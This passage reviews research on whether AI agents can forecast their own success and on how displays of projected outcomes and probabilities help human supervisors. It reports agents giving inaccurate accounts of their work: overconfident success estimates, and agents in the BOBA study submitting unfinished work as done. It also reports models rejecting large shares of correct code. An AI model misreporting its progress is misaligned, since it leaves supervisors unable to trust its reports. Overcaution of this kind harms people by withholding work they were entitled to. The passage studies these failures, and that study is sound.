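Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when the working agent had completed 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Mean confidence fell as the work went on, from 67% to 63% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 80% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 37% to 17% for Claude. Claude's last mean estimate was below its true success rate of 27%.

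Confidence fell by about the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop is not good evidence that the agents were becoming aware of trouble. AUROC stayed near 0.53 for GPT, rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini and fell from 0.62 to 0.52 for Claude. Claude's estimates dropped by 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones. A supervisor who stopped a run whenever the estimate fell would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Calibration error still improved (from 0.32 to 0.19 for GPT) because the lower estimates were closer to the low success rate.

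### Looking for bugs

The instruction to look for bugs produced the best calibration in all three models. It reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also took about twice as much work, which raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

In one task, an unsuccessful patch for the OpenLibrary website added an identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

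In that case the agent found a real fault, but a prompt that asks for problems could also lower every estimate by the same amount, which improves calibration whenever the estimates are too high. Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for working patches and for broken ones. GPT's estimates fell almost equally, by 11 points for working patches and 12 for broken ones. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so those two models did seem to find genuine faults. With 100 tasks, however, neither difference was statistically significant.

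### What recalibration can and cannot fix

If a prompt only lowers the estimates, a formula can do the same job for nothing. Platt scaling replaces each original score s with

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b))),

where a and b are constants fitted to past results. When Kaddour and colleagues applied this to GPT's ordinary estimates after the work, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, far better than the 0.30 achieved by looking for bugs.

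As long as a is positive, the formula keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58 and the estimates are no better at separating working patches from broken ones. An ECE as low as 0.01 on only 100 tasks probably means that the rescaled estimates bunch closely around 35%. The engineer with a threshold of 0.5 would now refuse nearly every patch. This avoids the loss of 3 per patch, but anyone who knew the 35% success rate could have done the same without the agent's estimates. An engineer with a threshold of 0.2 would accept nearly every patch.

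The models' Brier scores were also worse than those of a forecaster who always states the model's true success rate r. Such a forecaster scores r(1 − r), which is 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' best scores across the table's three conditions were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

A Brier skill score measures the improvement over such a constant as a fraction, where 0 means no improvement. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested Platt scaling and a more flexible method, isotonic regression, on two other coding benchmarks. Both methods greatly reduced the Brier score, but the skill scores stayed close to zero.

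Other studies found more useful information in agents' self-reports. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three of its methods, but concluded that the numbers still help to rank cases. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' stated confidence at the final step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across 15 model-benchmark combinations. Measures based on agreement between answers generally did worse. According to the paper's title, early uncertainty cannot predict failure, which is the reverse of the pattern in Kaddour and colleagues' results. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since Kaddour and colleagues used only difficult coding problems. Final-step confidence with an AUROC of 0.85 would be very useful for deciding whether to accept finished work, but it would come too late to help someone decide whether to authorise that work.

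### Reading a whole run

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) train a second model to estimate an agent's chance of success. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), is based on the observation that an average can hide the moment when a run went wrong. For example, if the mean token probabilities in four successive steps are 0.95, 0.93, 0.60 and 0.94, the overall average is 0.855. A run that stayed at 0.855 throughout would have the same average, without the drop at the third step.

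The method works as follows:

1. The agent carries out a task, and the software records the log-probability of every token it writes.
2. The software reduces this record to 48 numbers. They cover how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the first and last steps, and how long the run was.
3. A judge labels the run as a success or a failure. Zhang and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time.
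4. From a few hundred labelled runs, a logistic model learns a weight for each of the 48 numbers. It multiplies the numbers by their weights, adds them up and converts the total to a probability.

One version, HTC-Reduced, sets many of the weights to zero. A simple model is useful because labelled runs are scarce, and larger neural networks gave less stable results with 100 to 400 examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The table shows results on three sets of questions: SimpleQA (facts), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). Temperature scaling recalibrates confidence using a single fitted constant.

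| | SimpleQA: ECE / AUROC | GPQA: ECE / AUROC | HLE: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Token probability at last step | 0.101 / 0.699 | 0.424 / 0.614 | 0.686 / 0.604 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| HTC-Reduced | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

On GPQA, temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error but did not change discrimination. HTC removed slightly more error and also raised AUROC by almost 0.1, so the course of the run contains information that the last step lacks. On HLE, HTC cut ECE from 0.656 to 0.031 but raised AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.644, so it had mostly learned that the agents usually fail.

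A calibrator trained on one task can give badly wrong probabilities on a different kind of task. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to HLE. It ranked the runs as well as a calibrator trained on HLE itself, with an AUROC of 0.645, but its probabilities were far off, with an ECE of 0.504, because it had learned its success rate from easier questions. Transfer between similar tasks worked much better. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, which also requires looking up facts, compared with 0.082 for one trained on HotpotQA.

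Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven pooled benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a held-out set of tasks for general assistants. Its ECE was lower than that of a calibrator trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but so was its AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). An organisation that gives an agent a new kind of work could start with a general calibrator but would need to check the probabilities against some local results before comparing them with a threshold.

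HTC also needs token probabilities, which some model providers do not offer. In these experiments it scored completed runs, so, like the final-step estimates, it helps supervisors more in deciding whether to accept finished work than in deciding whether to authorise work beforehand.

### Training the agent to forecast

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains the agent itself to give better confidence estimates. At every step, the agent writes its next action and its confidence that the whole task will succeed. Earlier methods mostly rewarded confidence that matched the correctness of a single answer or step. Hathidara argues that this is the wrong target for a long task, because several moves may be reasonable at any point and only the final result shows whether the agent succeeded.

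The training method has the agent attempt each task six times. The result of each attempt, Y, is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it becomes the label for every step in that attempt. If the agent stated confidence c, it earns a reward of

1 − (c − Y)².

The agent's reward for its forecast is one minus the Brier score, so it gets the highest average reward by stating the probability it believes. If the true chance of success is 0.2, stating 0.2 gives an average reward of 0.84, and stating 0.9 gives 0.35. The agent also gets a reward for completing the task.

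Hathidara mainly used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (an online shop). In a first experiment with recorded runs, training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop.

Those figures compare every step of every successful run with every step of every failed run, and such a pooled score can be high for reasons that have little to do with foresight, such as the length of the runs. If successful runs take 10 steps and failed ones take 50, a rule that gives later steps lower confidence would reach an AUROC of 0.9 without using any information about what the agent was doing. In Hathidara's recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79, 0.86 and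 0.80, beating the trained agent in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained agent's confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so some of the gain was genuine.

Differences in task difficulty can also inflate the score. Suppose an agent succeeds on five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six attempts at a hard one. It states a 0.9 probability of success before every easy attempt and 0.2 before every hard one. The pooled AUROC is 0.83, even though the agent's estimates don't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at either task.

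To separate these effects, Hathidara trained the agent on live attempts in ALFWorld and calculated AUROC for several kinds of comparison. The right-hand column gives the range across four versions of the reward.

| What the score compares | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| All successful and failed runs, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Different tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
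| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Attempts at the same task, at the same step | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

The pooled AUROC improved with all four rewards. Scores for different tasks also rose, but only one of the four gains was statistically significant. The agent did not get measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Training mainly helped it recognise hard tasks sooner. At the first step, before any feedback, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

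A supervisor deciding which tasks to authorise needs this comparison between tasks. But when Hathidara simulated that decision by keeping only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the untrained agent succeeded on 36% of them and the trained agents on 35–36%. The untrained agent already ranked whole tasks fairly well after a few steps. A supervisor deciding whether to interrupt a particular run needs the comparison within a task, where training made no clear difference.

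Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but Hathidara acknowledges that much of this came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always stating 5.7% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

In live training on TextWorld, comparisons within a task improved during the first three steps, but the AUROC was still only 0.51, and a control agent trained without the confidence reward scored 0.52. A larger 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.70 to 0.73 in ALFWorld, a change within the margin of error.

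### Models released since mid-2026

Kaddour, Zhang and Hathidara all used models from 2025 or earlier, and agents have since become much more capable. The more recent *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026. Each model had to accept or reject 2,180 finished pieces of code. Every incorrect piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request, so a reviewer could not score well by recognizing which tasks were hard.

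On average, the verdicts were right 53% of the time. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 rejected 41–58% of the correct code. These results show that newer models can be too doubtful as well as too confident, but they do not measure calibration because the verdicts did not include probabilities.

Neither habit helps a supervisor much. Every model's acceptance rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for correct code than for wrong code. Suppose 80% of the code is correct, and a reviewer accepts 55% of the correct code and 40% of the wrong code. Its approval raises the chance that code is correct from 80% to about 85%, but it rejects 45% of the correct code.

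The agents in the same study also completed only 66–84% of the requests in a series of twenty and submitted the rest in the mistaken belief that they were done. Telling the agents once that verification had failed and giving them one chance to repair the work raised the share of series completed from 51% to 59%, so they could evidently fix some of their mistakes once alerted.

Newer agents also struggle to forecast how long they will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to estimate their working time before rebuilding a series of programs. Both tended to answer about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because its runs happened to take about that long. Its forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs averaged 85. GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes, but its runs averaged 17.5.

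Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave the later models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the documentation and then a chance to try out the program, but their forecasts did not become consistently more accurate. In a broader test on 222 tasks, Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also tended to overestimate their running times. An agent can therefore be too pessimistic about time while too optimistic about success, so a supervisor cannot apply the same correction to both forecasts.

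## Showing supervisors the projected results of a plan

Much of the research on displaying projected outcomes comes from US military laboratories. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes two screens developed there, one for an operator who chooses between plans for a group of unmanned vehicles and the other for a soldier who glances at a robot's status while on patrol.

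### What the displays contain

The planning screen belongs to IMPACT, a system for defending a coastal military base with air, ground and sea vehicles. A software agent proposes plan A, which it considers best, and plan B as an alternative. A later version of the screen has three parts:

- **Maps:** each plan has its own map. Larger vehicle icons stand for faster vehicles, and a small symbol on each vehicle gives its time to the goal. A faded vehicle is one whose capabilities or timing are uncertain.
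- **Comparison chart:** the chart has scales for time, coverage, fuel endurance and general capability. Each plan appears as a circle on every scale, and a higher circle means a more acceptable result. The criteria run from left to right in order of importance. A hollow circle marks an uncertain estimate.
- **Text:** a panel gives the agent's reasoning, its predicted outcomes and any assumptions it made where it lacked information.

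The chart is good for choosing between A and B, because the operator can see at once that A is faster and B covers more ground. It is less useful for judging whether either plan is good enough, since a circle's height doesn't give a value in minutes or litres. A hollow circle also doesn't show how far off the estimate could be.

The patrol screen for the Autonomous Squad Member (ASM), a simulated small robot that travels with infantry, shows the resources the robot is expected to use. Each resource has a symbol, such as a battery, with squares beside it for the amount. A solid square is a certain loss and a faint one is a possible loss. A battery with one solid and one faint square means the robot will lose one level of charge and may lose two. The squares give a rough range but no probability.

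Cha and colleagues also describe a display by Fuchs and colleagues for supervising a swarm of drones. The map shades the area that each drone has covered or will cover, and leaves blank the area it doesn't have enough battery to reach. A yellow line means that the drone can reach a waypoint but not return. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to work out what a 30% charge means for the mission.

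### Choosing between two plans

Mercado and colleagues (2016) ran the first IMPACT experiment, and Stowers and colleagues ran a second one with a revised screen. University participants had two minutes to choose between plans A and B. During each trial, they received alerts about weather, sea state, road conditions or enemy activity. The agent lacked this information, which made plan B the better choice in three-eighths of the trials. A participant who always accepted plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time, and doing better required noticing when an alert favored plan B.

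Mercado and colleagues compared three displays. The first showed the basic plan (Level 1 of the SAT model), the second added the agent's reasoning (Levels 1 and 2), and the third also added projections with some marks for uncertainty (all three levels). According to Cha and colleagues' summary, adding the reasoning improved performance, but adding the projections had little further effect. The projections did raise participants' trust in the agent, which is worrying if they don't also make better decisions as a result.

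Stowers and colleagues started from a display that already included the reasoning, then added projections in one condition and projections plus uncertainty marks in another. Their main finding was that performance improved when the display marked what was uncertain and explained why, for instance because nobody knew the condition of a road. The revised screen also put both plans on the same scales. The original had stacked its charts, so people had to compare the plans one feature at a time. Differences between the two experiments could therefore come from the layout, but this does not affect comparisons within the second experiment.

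The task may explain why reasoning and uncertainty helped more than projections. In the trials where plan B was better, the agent had computed its forecast without the latest news. If an alert reports that a road has flooded, the operator can't tell from a projected arrival time of 12 minutes whether the plan uses that road, but can learn this from an explanation of the agent's reasoning. A note that the road's condition is uncertain identifies the problem directly.

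### Why adding levels cannot isolate the effect of projections

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experimental studies of transparency and found that all of them used cumulative designs like these, in which each display keeps everything from the previous one and adds more. Such a design can estimate what projections add for someone who already has the reasoning. It cannot show what projections do by themselves.

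The invented figures below give the percentage of correct decisions in two possible cases.

| Display | Projections are useless | Projections duplicate the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 60% | 60% |
| Plan and reasoning | 75% | 75% |
| Plan, reasoning and projections | 75% | 75% |
| Plan and projections | 60% | 75% |

A cumulative experiment tests only the first three rows, which are the same in both cases and match the pattern that Mercado and colleagues found. A designer with room for only one kind of information needs the fourth row. Cumulative experiments therefore do not test Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the display in that row might be enough for an operator who is short of time.

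The fullest display always has the most to read, so clutter could also cancel out a real benefit from the projections. Level 3 of the SAT model includes both projections and uncertainty, and many experiments, including the one by Mercado and colleagues, add both at once, which mixes their effects. An experiment with all four displays in the table would separate the effect of reasoning from that of projections. Separating the effect of uncertainty as well would take more conditions, and more participants than most of these studies had.

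### Watching a robot

The ASM experiments tested whether projections help people who monitor a robot without controlling it. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had three groups of 15 students watch the simulated robot travel through six scenarios and answer questions along the way. The first group saw only the current state of the robot's resources. The second also saw zones on the map that would help or hinder the robot, such as rough ground or radio jamming. The third saw the zones plus the robot's projection of the resources it would have left at the end, with uncertain items faded.

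The table gives average scores on four of the eight questions, and the change in trust on an 11-item questionnaire.

| | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |
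| Change in trust, in points | −1.9 | +3.5 | −1.4 |

The large gains in the middle rows are unsurprising because the status-only display did not contain the answers, so Boyce and colleagues left such questions out when they compared all three groups. Projections made no significant difference to the answers between the two groups that saw the zones (p = 0.98).

That result is weak evidence against projections. None of the eight questions asked about the robot's condition at the end of its route, which is what the projections showed. With 15 people in each group, a moderate benefit could also have gone undetected. Trust rose only in the group that saw zones without projections. The overall pattern of change differed between the groups (p = 0.045), but no comparison between two groups was significant.

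In a second ASM study, Selkowitz and colleagues redesigned the screen and had every participant use four displays. According to Cha and colleagues, people understood the situation better and trusted the robot more when the display showed projections as well as the robot's goal and reasoning. Both gains disappeared when the display also marked the projections as uncertain. Stowers and colleagues had found that showing uncertainty had the opposite effect, but their participants had two minutes to make a choice and could read why something was uncertain, while the ASM participants had to interpret faint squares at a glance.

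The lower trust may have been appropriate, but the ASM participants made no decisions about the robot, so the experiment cannot show whether they were judging it more accurately or were just confused by the symbols.

### Showing the calculation behind the advice

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) measured decisions directly. Their 193 participants, mostly students, each chose between two unmanned vehicles in 120 missions. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and the importance of each factor varied between missions. Hazards on a vehicle's route, such as thunderstorms, changed its figures for these factors. A program called the Recommender presented the vehicle it recommended as plan A and the other as plan B, and participants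 had 60 seconds to pick one.

The Recommender erred by missing a hazard or miscalculating its effect. It was 65% reliable for one group of participants and 90% reliable for another. Participants did not know these figures, only that the program was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable, and they received feedback after every mission.

Each group was further divided between two displays. Both displays showed which vehicle was better on each criterion, with bars for the Recommender's final figures. The high-transparency display also showed how the Recommender had calculated them. Suppose a storm adds 14 minutes to a vehicle's journey, but the Recommender adds only 10. The map shows the correct 14 with either display. Participants with the simpler display have to work out the total again to find the mistake. In the high-transparency display, the bar shows the original time, a hazard symbol and the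 added 10, which participants can compare with the 14 on the map. If the Recommender has overlooked the storm, the bar has no hazard symbol for it.

The fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 94%. The hit rate was clearly lower with a 65% reliable Recommender than with a 90% reliable one when people used the simpler display, but the difference was not significant when they used the fuller display. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency removed the extra disuse that comes with less reliable advice.

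Their definition of a hit makes this conclusion less certain. Participants had to choose plan A correctly and also say correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate. In some missions the information contained a mistake, but plan A was still the better choice. A person who accepted plan A without noticing the mistake did not score a hit, although this would usually count as correct acceptance rather than disuse. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from people finding more mistakes rather than refusing good advice less often. Finding mistakes is still useful, because a supervisor who knows which input was wrong can correct it or watch for it next time.

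The fuller display did not help people reject bad advice, even though it made the mistakes easier to find. When the Recommender was 90% reliable, participants correctly rejected 67% of its wrong recommendations with the simpler display and 65% with the fuller one. When it was 65% reliable, participants with the fuller display rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues think that people who came to expect good advice stopped checking it carefully, but without eye tracking, the researchers could not tell whether people failed to look or looked and misunderstood.

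The evidence about misuse is also weaker than the evidence about hits. In the overall analysis, neither reliability nor its interaction with transparency had a significant effect on correct rejections. The difference between 65% and 76% was significant only in a planned comparison for the fuller display. The 90% reliable Recommender gave each participant at most 12 wrong recommendations, so each person's rejection rate is based on few cases.

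A more reliable program can have a higher rate of misuse and still lead to fewer bad decisions. If every faulty mission had included a wrong recommendation, people using the fuller display would have accepted about 3.5 wrong plans per 100 missions with the 90% reliable program and 8.4 with the 65% reliable one. Misuse is more dangerous in settings where accepting a single mistake can have severe consequences.

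Gegoff and colleagues classify the simpler display as Levels 1 and 2 of the SAT model, and the fuller one as adding Level 3. The boundary is hard to draw because the simpler display already gave the projected travel time and fuel use. The fuller one added the steps used to calculate them and the projected impact of each hazard. Because it added both reasoning and projections, the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. It also did not test the effect of showing success probabilities or ranges, since neither display included them.

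With the fuller display, correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds instead of 18, and participants rated their workload slightly lower (53 instead of 58 out of 100). Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to their use of graphics, where many earlier displays had used text. Participants' trust depended on the Recommender's reliability and did not change with the display, although their behavior did.

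### Robots that report their own chances

Conlon and colleagues tested a report that could help people decide whether to rely on a robot. Before each task, in which the robot had to cross a grid, it reported its FaMSeC outcome score in words, from "very bad" to "very good". The 155 online participants could let the robot drive, drive it themselves or abort.

The payment scheme gave them a reason to choose carefully. They started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a crash, 3 for an abort, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Letting the robot drive all the way therefore earned 5 points if it succeeded and none if it failed, while aborting at the start earned 2. By the threshold rule, relying on the robot was better than aborting if its chance of success was above 0.4. Driving 30 moves by hand left the same 2 points as aborting, so manual control was mainly useful for short,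 dangerous stretches.

Significantly fewer tasks failed when the robot gave a computed report than when it gave none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and report a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.22, but their test statistic and number of tasks imply about 0.15, which is usually considered small. People also aborted more tasks when they had the report. The fall in failures alone therefore doesn't show that they made better decisions, because someone who aborted every task would never fail.

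Some participants received randomly chosen words instead of computed reports. If receiving any report at all makes people more cautious, random reports should also reduce failures. But Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their statistical comparison of failures, so it remains unclear whether accurate reports help more than random ones.

Participants responded strongly to the wording of the random reports. They took over more of the driving after "bad" or "very bad" reports than after more favourable ones, and they tended to do so whether or not the reports were accurate. A robot that is wrong about its own ability can therefore lead people to rely on it when they should not. The tasks were also short and few, so participants had little chance to learn that a report was unreliable.

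On trust questionnaires, computed reports produced small increases in trust that were not statistically significant, while the robot's driving ability had a large effect. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people may have rated the robot's driving and ignored how accurately it assessed its own ability.

They also mention promising preliminary results from Israelsen's doctoral research (2019), in which reports from FaMSeC improved trust and performance in a supervisory task. Israelsen and colleagues believe the evidence already shows clear benefits from the framework. The experiment by Conlon and colleagues supports the narrower claim that a report given in advance changes who drives and can reduce failures in a simple task.

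### Reviews, and a result from 2025

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues supports transparency overall, but the benefits depend on the person's task. In six studies, participants responded to proposals, as in IMPACT. Three of these found that transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, and none found that it increased workload. Results for response times were mixed. In another five studies, people supervised a system and could step in, and most of the results were favourable. The remaining six involved only monitoring and showed no clear pattern, partly because monitoring produces little performance to measure.

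The 17 studies had between 10 and 176 participants each. Twelve used participants who were not experts in the task, and only four used people with relevant experience. Most of the evidence is therefore about students learning an unfamiliar interface, who might benefit from explanations that an experienced operator would not need. Experts might also make better use of projections, because they know what normally happens and can more easily spot an implausible one.

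Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear operators show how much display design matters. When they added information about automated components, some of it next to those components on the existing screens, operators responded faster and detected more problems. In a later experiment, an agent ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities. Operators with these screens detected fewer abnormal changes in the plant and checked less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant. In another study, airline pilots checked proposed diversions less when the planning system was more transparent, which could mean that they checked more efficiently or that they trusted the plan.

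*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a large benefit of transparency for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also made people depend on automation more. The meta-analysis covered several kinds of transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works, so its averages do not measure the effect of projections.

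Relying more on a system's advice can improve people's accuracy even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a system chooses between two options and is right 90% of the time. A person who accepts 80% of its advice at random will be right 74% of the time. If a more persuasive display raises acceptance to 90%, still at random, accuracy rises to 82%. Misuse also rises, because the person now accepts 90% of the wrong advice instead of 80%. Separate figures for hits and correct rejections are valuable because an average improvement in accuracy could hide this increase.

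Some evidence suggests the danger is real. Gegoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which greater transparency made people use automation less accurately because it biased them towards agreeing. Van de Merwe and colleagues, however, report that no study in their review found a decline in decision accuracy. Their search closed in January 2021 and covered only certain kinds of study, so it could have missed contrary results. Either way, the favourable averages do not guarantee that a new display will help people tell good advice from bad.

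Experiments that Pharmer and colleagues published in 2025 suggest that the kind of information matters. Students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with help from an imperfect advice program. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the program considered safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. They followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, which went against those rules, compared with 48% in an earlier study. They also followed less of its wrong advice, 68% instead of 85%. The explanation may not account for all of this improvement, because the program had also changed since the earlier study to take the rules into account.

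In the second experiment, half of the 56 students also saw the program's confidence in each recommendation. This made no significant difference to how often they followed correct or incorrect advice, or to how far apart the ships passed. The confidence figures may have been too similar to be useful. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the program's accuracy ranged from just under 60% in the hardest encounters to 100% in the easiest.

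## Expressing a probability of success in words, numbers and pictures

People interpret the same probability differently depending on how it is presented. Suppose the motorcycle gang has left town, so the doughnut truck can fail only by being late. Its software calculates an 80% chance of arriving within 30 minutes. The table shows five ways to display this probability on the dispatcher's screen.

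| Format | What the dispatcher sees | What it adds | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | "The truck is likely to arrive on time." | Quick to read and easy to say over a radio | The number |
| Percentage | "80% chance of arriving on time" | Easy to compare with a threshold | What the 80% is a share of |
| Frequency | "8 of 10 runs like this one arrive on time" | A group of runs that the figure refers to | Whether those runs were real or simulated |
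| Coloured scale | A bar that shades from red to green, with a marker in the green part | Easy to scan across many vehicles | The exact value, and why green starts where it does |
| Dots | 20 dots along a time axis, 16 of them before the 30-minute mark | How early or late the truck could be | Outcomes much rarer than 1 in 20 |

### Words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities such terms conveyed in the panel's statements. Across 17 languages, people gave numbers closer to 50% than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely".

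Publishing a key to probability terms does not ensure that readers interpret the terms as intended. In an experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), readers' numbers differed from the official scale even when they could look it up, and readers disagreed widely with one another. Printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers' numbers closer to the scale and helped them tell the terms apart.

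The wider a printed range is, the less informative it is. On the IPCC's scale, the truck is "likely" to arrive on time, but so is a truck with a 67% chance, which is well below the dispatcher's threshold of 80%.

Robots' verbal labels have the same limitation. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM, a chat interface for operators of underwater vehicles. An operator can ask why a vehicle is spiralling up, and MIRIAM lists the possible reasons with a confidence label for each. It uses "high" above 80%, "medium" from 40% to 80% and "low" below 40%. A probability of 80% therefore gets the same label as 41% but a different one from 81%.

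Informal feedback from MIRIAM's users suggested that phrases such as "it is likely" might reduce their confidence in the system. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues therefore doubted that such phrases suit high-risk work, but they left user tests for later.

### Percentages and frequencies

A percentage avoids the vagueness of words, but people can still misunderstand what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, asked pedestrians in five cities what this forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on about 3 of 10 days with conditions like tomorrow's. New York was the only city where a majority chose this meaning. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time, and the next was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

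A percentage alone leaves out the reference class, the set of cases it refers to. A dispatcher who reads "80% delivery success" could think that 80% of the doughnuts will arrive. "8 of 10 runs like this one arrive on time" prevents that misreading because it counts runs, but it could be mistaken for a record of past runs. If the figure comes from simulation, "in 80 of 100 simulated runs, the truck arrived on time" is clearer.

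Frequencies also help when people must combine several probabilities. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola et al., 2016) cites work by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in which people reasoned better about problems stated as counts, and medical experts judged the meaning of a positive test more accurately. For example, suppose that 80% of runs succeed, and a warning light comes on in 90% of the runs that will fail and 20% of those that will succeed. These percentages make it hard to see how likely a run is to fail when the light is on. In counts, 20 of 100 runs fail, 18 of them with the light on, and 80 succeed, 16 of them with the light on. So 18 of the 34 runs with the light on fail, or about half. A dispatcher who only has to compare one probability with one threshold may gain less from counts.

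A numerical probability can also be better than a recommendation alone. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost, given a budget, the cost of salting and the cost of failing to salt when it was needed. People who saw probabilities made better decisions than people who were told the optimal choice. The optimal choice is best on average, but it sometimes means salting a road that never freezes. People may stop following the advice after a few such cases, whereas a stated probability prepares them for some unnecessary salting.

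### Colours and dots

Colour works well for scanning but poorly for reading a value. Kay and colleagues excluded gradient plots, which show more probable values as more opaque, from their experiment because people read opacity less accurately than height, width or area. They also mention a study in which drivers of electric cars worried less about running out of charge when a gradient replaced a single estimate of the remaining range. Less worry is a benefit, but it doesn't show that drivers made better decisions about when to recharge. A scale divided into red, amber and green bands has the same problem as verbal labels, since a small change near a boundary can change the colour but even a large change within a band does not.

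A quantile dotplot replaces shading with objects that people can count. To make one for the truck's arrival time:

1. Choose the number of dots. With 20 dots, each one represents a 5% chance.
2. Divide the forecast into 20 equally probable slices and find the middle of each. The middle of the earliest slice is the time by which the truck has a 2.5% chance of having arrived. The next is the time for 7.5%, and so on up to 97.5%.
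3. Put a dot on the time axis at each of these 20 times, and stack dots that are close together.

If the arrival times follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 minutes and a standard deviation of 6, the dots run from 13.2 to 36.8 minutes:

| Minutes | 12–15 | 15–18 | 18–21 | 21–24 | 24–27 | 27–30 | 30–33 | 33–36 | 36–39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | ● | ● | ●●● | ●●●● | ●●●● | ●●● | ●● | ● | ● |

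Sixteen of the 20 dots are at or before 30 minutes, which gives the 80%. Readers can use the same picture for other deadlines. If the customer wants the doughnuts within 27 minutes, 13 dots are early enough, so the chance is about 65% (the exact figure is 63%).

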